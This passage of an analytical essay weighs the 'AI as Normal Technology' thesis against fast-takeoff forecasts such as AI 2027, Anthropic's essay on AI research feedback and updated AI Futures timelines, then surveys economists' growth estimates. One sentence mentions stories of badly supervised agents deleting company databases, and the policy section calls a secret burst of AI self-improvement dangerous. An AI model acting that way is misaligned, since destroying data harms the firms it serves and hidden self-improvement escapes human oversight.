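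None of this depends on jaggedness, and all of it would apply equally to a model as good at law and nursing as at code. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people, since they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. *At a glance*, an index to their essays, sums up another 2025 piece with the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

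Even so, better models would raise some of the speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for the limits in the lower rows of the table than for those in the upper rows, though they do not rank the limits this way themselves.

| Speed limit | What would loosen it | Would a much better model be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable performance | Fewer errors on long tasks | Largely |
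| Unwritten knowledge | Access to an organisation's staff, records and daily work | Partly, since the organisation has to grant access |
| Learning from real use | Better simulators, or models that need fewer trials | Partly, since experiments on people take time |
| Users' habits | Practice, and products that require less skill | Partly |
| Safety rules | A record of safe use, and the consent of regulators | No |
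| Old ways of organising work | New jobs, procedures, contracts and laws | No, though AI could help people plan them |

Change could therefore be slow even if AI were good at everything. But a forecast of decades holds only if the lower rows of the table apply to most of the economy. Rules and old procedures constrain a hospital much more than a new advertising agency, so the forecast should hold better for hospitals.

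### Later concessions

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about one way they could be wrong. In April 2025 they thought AI would probably take over AI research gradually. That September they wrote that obstacles outside the technology would remain even if AI could improve its own design. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, the strongest form of AI research feedback.

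By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He said this in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He still held that nothing a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

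These statements are hard to reconcile completely. If the decisive obstacles lie outside the technology, self-improving AI should face them like any other AI. Narayanan and Kapoor single it out, so they seem to accept that a large enough jump in ability could weaken some of those obstacles, though they have not said which ones.

A second clarification came from an exchange with the writer Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers in areas such as hacking and biological weapons justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they said that they had always had separate arguments for jobs and for misuse. Their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while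 the one about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

Cyberattacks are an important exception to a theory of slow impact. A criminal gang can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital it attacks may take years to replace its software. Finding software flaws is also among AI's fastest-improving skills, so an uneven gain could have large effects quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places at risk.

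They recommend building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by paying people to find and report flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They prefer this to restricting access to powerful models because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

### Objections and replies

*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with personal computers, because AI reaches anyone with a phone as soon as a company releases it, whereas electricity needed power stations and wiring. It argues that closer matches are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. It adds that surveys of adults probably miss the heaviest users, because they leave out AI that businesses build into their own software.

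Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what purpose, and that deployment alone is not diffusion. But in September 2025 they said they had been wrong to attribute the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias. People took up the internet gradually in the 1990s, learning as prices fell and websites multiplied, whereas a new AI capability arrives all at once and they have to decide straight away whether to use it.

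They think that removing the wait "probably made diffusion slightly faster" while making it feel dramatically faster. "Slightly" is a judgement, not a measurement, and it is most plausible for large organisations, where waiting for access was only one of many delays. For a freelancer or a new company with no old procedures to replace, that wait may have been most of the delay.

The next objection is that AI could do the integration work itself. According to the critique, the 2025 claim about hand-written software is already false, because some companies now write very little code by hand and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. An agent like this might also connect a firm's databases, learn its procedures and train its staff.

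Narayanan and Kapoor answered much of this in their June 2026 essay. They argue that writing code was never the bottleneck, and cite research in which AI agents led developers to write eight times as many lines but publish only 30% more releases. This is a good answer on code, although it largely undermines their earlier point about the million lines around a recommendation model. Their answer is less convincing on unwritten knowledge, because an agent that worked inside a firm for months could read the firm's messages and ask its staff questions, as a new employee does.

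In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them put AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as a sign that AI companies were accepting how much work adoption takes. A practical way to follow this dispute is to watch whether agents begin to do those engineers' jobs. If they do, one of the main limits on the speed of adoption will have weakened.

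Competition could also speed up AI adoption. A firm that lets AI act unsupervised saves on wages, and its rivals may have to copy it or close. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they expect firms that have people check every AI decision to lose out to less careful ones. But they think poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Where carelessness does not hurt a firm's business, they look to regulation, which ended similarly careless competition in meatpacking and steamboats by making companies pay for the harm they caused.

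Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators did much to stop them, partly because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. They accept that some uses of AI will be like this. Recruitment may be one, since applicants rarely find out why a firm rejected them. Competition could spread AI quickly in such fields.

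Their argument from AI's mistakes will also weaken as AI makes fewer of them. In June 2026 they wrote that even if the technical barriers disappeared, people could still choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy. That is true, but the forecast of slow change would then depend on voters and governments making this choice and keeping to it under commercial pressure.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that stories of badly supervised agents deleting company databases attract attention because they are unusual. But news reports are poor evidence of whether careless use is already spreading, since most careless use causes no visible accident. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in what we know.

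The last objection is to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that earlier technologies helped people think or act, while AI imitates thinking itself and could in principle do almost any kind of work. Such a change could be slow and still be unprecedented. The slowness of institutions, on this argument, is not evidence about AI itself. The critic nevertheless grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035.

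Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that they compared AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay, and that they never sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. In their 2025 guide, they reduced the thesis to the claim that a long chain of causes separates AI's capabilities from its effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. They called this claim "very weak".

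Few people would dispute the weak claim, but it cannot support a forecast of decades without historical evidence, because a long chain could take five years to work through or fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor base their timescale on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. If the critic is right that AI belongs in a different class, the forecast loses its main support, but showing that the effects will come fast would still require separate evidence.

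## The view that progress is general and its effects will come fast

People who expect AI to transform the economy within years have two main arguments, and either could be right without the other. The generality argument is that AI's abilities rise together, so its ability in weaker fields such as law lags behind its ability in code by a few years but keeps improving. The feedback argument is that AI only needs to be good at AI research at first, because it will then help build better systems that learn everything else.

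Companies could still train models for one occupation after another even if a shortage of computing power held back AI research. And if skill at code did not help with law at all, faster research might still find a better way to teach models law. Both arguments also require employers to adopt the new systems quickly, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

### The generality argument

AI has already overcome several weaknesses that once looked fundamental. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* points out that models used to fail at explaining jokes, working out what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles, and then became good at all three. It adds that every capability Anthropic can measure has followed the same upward curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Those two examples come from Anthropic's own software work, so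 they are weak evidence about fields such as nursing. The jokes and riddles are better evidence, although they are short tasks with plenty of written examples.

Where written examples are scarce, AI companies can buy more. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) writes that a company can pay enough people to let it record them at work, then add the recordings to the next round of training. In principle this works for any occupation. Developers could also build artificial checks of the kind Wei and Karpathy have in mind.

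Weaker fields have to improve about as fast as code does to lag by only a few years. Suppose a model's time horizon in law is 1/64 of its horizon in programming. If the legal horizon doubles every four months, which is Anthropic's figure for recent progress on software tasks, law will reach programming's present level in two years. If it doubles once a year, law will take six years, and by then programming will be much further ahead. AI gets better at law in both cases, so evidence of improvement doesn't settle the matter unless it also shows how fast the improvement is.

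This makes training the weakest step. A model trained on recordings of experts learns to imitate them, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics by practising on problems whose answers could be checked automatically. As with Lee's salesperson, a recording doesn't show how people would have responded to a different approach. The argument still needs evidence that bought data and artificial checks can produce gains like those in code, at a price companies will pay.

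Ease of checking seems to matter even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The forecast 90% horizon on those tasks is closer to hours or days. The forecast covers one favourable kind of work, but if it is roughly right, AI is far more capable on easily checked tasks than on others.

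### Whether everything depends on jaggedness

In the same September 2026 essay, theahura argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it covers the full human range, "smoothing out the jaggedness". On this view, anyone who thinks it can should expect no jobs to remain for people, while those who disagree should expect some.

The argument has three premises: there is some number of jobs, AI will end up doing any job it does better than a person, and AI can do everything better than a person. If AI creates new jobs, the same premises apply, so AI will end up doing those too. This responds to people who expect AI to create new work the way factory automation created jobs in robotics and maintenance.

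Most critics attack the third premise. theahura replies that nobody has explained why AI could not do some particular thing a person does, and that the burden of proof has moved to the sceptics. That is a reasonable position on what AI will eventually be able to do, but it does not establish when, which a forecast of fast effects requires. The second premise also leaves the timing open, since AI could "end up" doing a job thirty years after it becomes better at it.

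theahura allows one exception, the demand for things because a person made them, and compares it to the trade in hand-carved souvenirs. The exception may be larger than that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain answerable for important decisions, and a country that requires a human judge is not expressing a taste for handicrafts. How much work this protects depends on law and public opinion, so a perfectly smooth AI would still leave part of the dispute open.

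### The feedback argument

Anthropic's essay makes the case for AI research feedback. It says Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short in choosing which goals to pursue. An obvious objection is that choosing the goals matters most.

Anthropic replies that AI advances mostly when researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is good at this kind of work. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Anthropic thinks progress will continue to accelerate even if Claude never acquires good judgement about research, because each researcher can direct far more work.

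If choosing research directions took 5% of a researcher's time and AI did everything else instantly, each researcher could direct 20 times as much work, but no more than that until AI took over some of the choosing too. Anthropic's more optimistic reading is that models will eventually learn judgement, as they have learned other skills they at first lacked.

To reach a changed economy, the feedback argument needs all of the following to be true:

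1. AI takes over most of the programming and experiments in AI research.
2. Research as a whole speeds up, although people still choose its direction and computing power is limited.
3. Better models keep speeding up research by more than new discoveries become harder to make.
4. The faster research produces models that are good at medicine, law and other work far from programming.
5. Hospitals, courts and firms start using those models soon afterwards.

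The companies' own figures support step 1, and METR's November report on Anthropic supports step 2. Step 4 is the weakest. Anthropic says it expects the skills of an AI that can do AI research to transfer to the rest of science, but it gives no evidence. A laboratory that works ten times as fast does not get ten times as much data on whether patients recover or relapse. The best reply is that faster research might lead to models that learn from far fewer examples, as people do, which would make the shortage of data matter much less.

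Anthropic is also cautious about step 5. It describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls but today's AI spreads widely, so that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. In the second, which Anthropic thinks is the most likely on present evidence, people still set the direction of AI research while AI does most of the rest, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI designs its own successors without human help. The staffing figures are predictions by a company that sells AI, and the essay does not derive them from data.

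Even in the third future, Anthropic does not expect industry or society to change immediately. It writes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. For most people, bottlenecks outside the laboratory would still limit the pace of change. So one of the main statements of the feedback argument makes a stronger case for fast AI research than for fast change in daily life.

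### AI 2027

The best-known version of the feedback argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Published in April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI development slows down and one in which companies race ahead. The authors later explained in a note that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

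Most of the authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that regularly revises its dates. Its milestones are stages in the feedback argument:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
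- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the first of these dates from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. They assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially, which gives

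months to an Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)),

where u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which human engineers become dispensable, and d is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which give about 21 months, or roughly May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo took 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound, which would push the date back to spring 2030.

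The AI Futures Project also made estimates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But each method depends on the forecasters' guesses about what level of uplift, revenue or time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The group admitted that it might have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its views, and Eli Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift figures.

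### How the scenario compares with events

In the same August update, the forecasters compared *AI 2027* with events and found that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. The 70–90% range is wide because the result depends on which measures the forecasters include and how they combine them. They chose the measures and assessed their own scenario, although they published their estimates.

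The uplift to AI research, which drives all the later events in the scenario, was much further behind than the other measures. The authors attributed part of that shortfall to having overestimated the uplift at the start of the scenario.

The scenario was less accurate about how people would respond. In it, China's government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen. The biggest error the group found in grading it was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. AI as Normal Technology reports a similar pattern in an essay about 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. This record counts in favour of his forecasts for steps 1 to 3 of the feedback argument but gives little support to those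 for step 5.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The forecasters got new evidence on 5 November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's more exact estimate of 1.9 gives roughly the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

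They concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates have moved. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's dates for an Automated Coder, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's. "Strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them and more cheaply.

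| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's report | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

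The dates moved later during 2025 and much earlier during 2026. At the start of 2026 Lifland did not expect even an Automated Coder until 2032, but by November he expected a superhuman researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but swings this large suggest that any single date deserves little confidence. Some of the disagreement also comes from intuition. In an explanation published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that, apart from the numbers they put into their model, he and Kokotajlo disagreed about the Automated Coder mostly because of a "pure vibes-level difference".

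Most of the simpler methods in the November update predict a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and directions. Others extend the speed-ups that staff report or the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated. Several use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect more than one of them. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, but the group could not firmly explain why the unrestricted model had been so wrong.

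METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed across that range, the part due to AI is between about 1.2 and 2.6. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The scores also come mainly from structured work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that its index measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. The speed-up is therefore much better evidence for step 2 of the feedback argument than for step 4.

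The forecasters' model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that progress in data keeps up with progress in algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would push the dates back a bit, at least if AI-generated data turns out to be a poor substitute for real data. His guess is about the Automated Coder, and programming has unusually good data, so the delay could be longer for work whose records are private or do not exist.

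Others who expect rapid progress disagree about the dates. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has begun to automate mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in that community still think the most extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months.

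Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically possible. The group says it had not been clear about this before. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. If it does, the actual dates could be later than forecast, even if the group is right about the technology.

### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both camps published in Asterisk that November, lists 11 points of agreement.

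The most important point of agreement is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably move to other tasks, and automating one part of AI research will shift the bottleneck to another part. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before then. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal and their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

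That concession is consistent with their earlier argument, because they expect deployment to be slow. They also deny that a laboratory could build strong AGI by making language models larger. They think a system could become that capable only by learning from its use in the world, which would limit the speed of progress. theahura is therefore right that much depends on whether AI can match people at everything, but the two camps also disagree about whether it could learn to do so in a laboratory.

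Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. By June 2026 Anthropic was already describing one of the benchmarks they had listed, the programming test SWE-bench, as saturated. The two sides disagree about what such scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could be superhuman on SWE-bench without being able to replace software engineers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real-world ability but considers it smaller, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

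The two sides agreed more easily on the policy points. Both say nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave in line with people's values, and that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. They want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they say a secret burst of rapid AI self-improvement would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt self-improvement would go that far, because they expect a shortage of real-world data to limit it.

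The two sides no longer share one of their agreed forecasts. In 2025, both thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did then. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland were among those who gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They had also agreed that even at the end of 2029 AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would plausibly fix such failures within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

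## What uneven gains would imply for the pace of impact

Suppose AI kept getting better at code and mathematics but improved only slowly at everything else. The effect on the economy would depend on how much of the economy's work is coding and mathematics, and on how well doing more of that work can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists have tried to estimate both, and their figures for AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of ten or more.

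### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low estimate in 2024 and published it the next year as *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how improvements in parts of an economy add up:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

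Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The share of tasks is weighted by value, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing.

Acemoglu took his inputs from earlier studies. Researchers had rated which tasks language models could speed up substantially, and these made up 19.9% of the economy. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of such tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. In experiments with writers and customer service agents, AI reduced labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so AI would cut their total cost by about 14.4%. The gain is therefore 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

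He thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while much other work depends on context and has no objective measure of success. This reasoning is close to Wei's verifier's law. When he allows for these hard-to-learn tasks, his estimate falls below 0.53%. It would fall by about that much if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on them as on the rest.

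The multiplication is sound for small changes, but newer models have made its inputs out of date. The task ratings describe what GPT-4 could do, and the experiments tested chatbots that helped people with short pieces of work, not agents that work through long tasks. The 23% is based on a different kind of AI. If firms found it profitable to use AI on every task in the original 19.9%, the gain would be 2.9% over ten years. If the saving on each task also doubled, the gain would be 5.7%, still less than 0.6 points a year. The rule gives a much larger gain only if AI takes on tasks outside the original list.

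Most other estimates are higher. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect AI to add between 0.5 and 1.3 points to TFP growth each year, depending on how widely firms adopt it and how many tasks they can profitably automate. At 0.7 points a year, TFP would rise by about 7% over a decade, ten times Acemoglu's total. The OECD expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, is closer to Acemoglu, with a total gain of 1.5% by 2035.

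*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the estimate leaves out research and development, and argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make advances with computing power. The omission is serious for a forecast of AI's whole effect, because a better research method keeps producing gains long after firms have cut the cost of their existing tasks. Aghion and Bunel, whose own estimates are higher, similarly expect those gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

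### How tasks fit together

For large improvements, the result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ. If one kind of task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which its use rises relative to the other. When σ is high, more of one task easily makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the others are worth.

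Suppose AI makes people ten times as productive at tasks that make up 30% of the work, and everything else stays the same. If output was 1 before, and nobody changes tasks, it becomes

[s × a^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where s is the improved share, here 0.3, and a is the improvement, here 10. At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, so output is 1/(0.03 + 0.7) = 1.37. At σ = 1 the formula involves a division by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches a^s, or 10^0.3, which is about 2.

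These figures assume that everyone keeps doing the same work. If workers can move to wherever they are most useful, output is instead

[s × a^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if nobody changes tasks | Output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (tasks substitute perfectly) | 3.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.58 |
| 0 (tasks needed in fixed proportion) | 1.0 | 1.37 |

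The bottom row could describe a clinic where 30% of staff time goes to writing notes and 70% to treating patients, and every patient needs both. If AI makes the notes ten times faster but the people who wrote them cannot treat patients, the clinic treats no more patients than before. If they can all treat patients, each patient takes 73% as much staff time and the clinic can treat 37% more. Retraining a typist as a nurse takes more than a month, so the gain would start near the left-hand column and move towards the right-hand one as people retrained.

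When tasks are complements, further progress in the same tasks adds less and less. At an elasticity of 0.5, if nobody changes tasks, a second tenfold improvement raises output only from 1.37 to 1.42. Unlimited improvement would raise it only to 1/0.7, or 1.43. By the same calculation, if software made up 2% of the economy, an infinite supply of it would make the economy about 2% richer. At an elasticity of 1 there is no such ceiling, and each further tenfold improvement in the 30% doubles output again.

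Elasticity matters much less when the changes are as small as those Acemoglu assumes. If AI saves 14.4% on 4.6% of tasks and workers are free to move, any elasticity between 0 and 1 gives a gain of about 0.7%. His forecast is therefore low almost entirely because the share of tasks and the saving are small, whereas complementarity keeps a forecast low when AI becomes very good at some of the work.

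### Weak links in growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), applies this reasoning to the whole American economy. It calls tasks "weak links" when each is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output. In the model, a firm can do each task with people or machines, and it switches to machines when they become cheaper.

When automation is gradual, firms save almost nothing at first by switching a task from people to machines, because they switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the automated task keeps getting cheaper. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If AI's abilities instead jumped suddenly, and a model went from useless to far cheaper than a person in one release, firms could save money at once.

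They find that if machines had kept improving but had done only the tasks they did in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the benefit of past automation therefore came from giving machines new tasks, and far less came from making them better at the tasks they already did.

Some caution about the history is warranted because Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks firms automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that firms automate the tasks where labour is most expensive.

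The model projects that growth will speed up for at least the next 50 years, because machines help produce ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the private economy's historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. No real economy could do that, but it shows how sensitive the result is to the speed of automation. Even in the faster case, incomes become infinite only when the last weak links disappear. These numbers come from a March 2026 draft and may change.

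In another paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones illustrates the argument with a simple example. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He also argues that weak links could bring harm sooner while delaying the benefits, because an attacker only has to damage one link. For example, someone might use an AI that was superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology lab. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for cyberattacks.

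In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks weak links account for most of the disagreement between economists and the people who build AI. Jones and the blogger Bayesian Investor both take powerful AI seriously but differ widely on growth. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Jones's fastest scenario has growth rising to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

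The two assumptions that most need scrutiny are the value of σ and a fixed set of tasks. For σ, Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, which supports strong complementarity but measures substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. They also treat inventions as better ways to do an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a satellite-guided tractor. But firms sometimes remove a task altogether, as when a shop moves online and no longer needs anyone at the till. If AI helped firms redesign their work so that it depended less on whatever remained scarce, weak links would hold back growth less than an elasticity estimated from the past suggests.

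### When concentrated gains mean slow growth

Four conditions follow from this arithmetic. Each one closes off a way in which a narrow lead could still change the economy quickly.

1. **The affected share is small.** At an elasticity of 0.5, with nobody changing tasks, a tenfold improvement in 5% of the work raises output by about 5%. If it affects 30% of the work, the gain is 37%, and if that arrived within five years it would add about 6.5% a year to growth.
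2. **Tasks are strong complements.** If σ were 1 or higher, there would be no ceiling, and AI could keep raising output by improving only at what it already did well.
3. **There is little transfer.** The ceiling rises quickly as AI learns other work. If the share of work that AI makes ten times as productive grew from 30% to 90%, output would go from 1.37 to 5.3 times its original level. Over five years that would mean growth of about 31% a year, and over 50 years about 2.7%.
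4. **AI research feedback is weak.** Strong feedback could produce models that are good at other work even if skill at code did not transfer directly, and it could speed up research in other fields too.

The first two conditions are plausible for code and mathematics taken alone. Few people do either for most of their working day, and a program is worth little until someone decides what it should do, reviews it and puts it to use. Transfer and feedback are therefore the conditions most likely to fail. People who expect a fast transformation can accept that weak links hold back growth while some tasks require people, and still argue that AI will soon learn those tasks.

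The supply of computing power, data and judgement can also limit how much AI coding speeds up AI research. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (August 2025) noted that some people expected automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubted it would have so large an effect. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) what would follow if AI research sped up. With so few participants, the survey is more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them.

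### What forecasters expected in 2026

Many economists seem to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that change would be slow even if AI became good at most work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median economist predicted American economic growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030, slightly above most official forecasts, with TFP growth of 1.2%. The median economist also expected the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have or want a job, to fall from 62.6% to 61%, mostly for demographic reasons.

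On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including a 14% chance of rapid progress. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. Even then, the median economist predicted growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with the economy about 25% larger than it would be without rapid progress.

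That is a surprisingly small gain. In the example above, a tenfold improvement in 90% of the work raised output more than fivefold. To get 25%, economists must expect either firms to use little of what AI can do or a few remaining tasks to hold back everything else. In their written explanations, they most often cite slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cite shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

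Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economy came more from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how fast AI would improve. This suggests that better benchmark results alone will not make the forecasts converge. However, their survey ended before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so it doesn't show whether economists would be as confident in slow adoption after seeing them.

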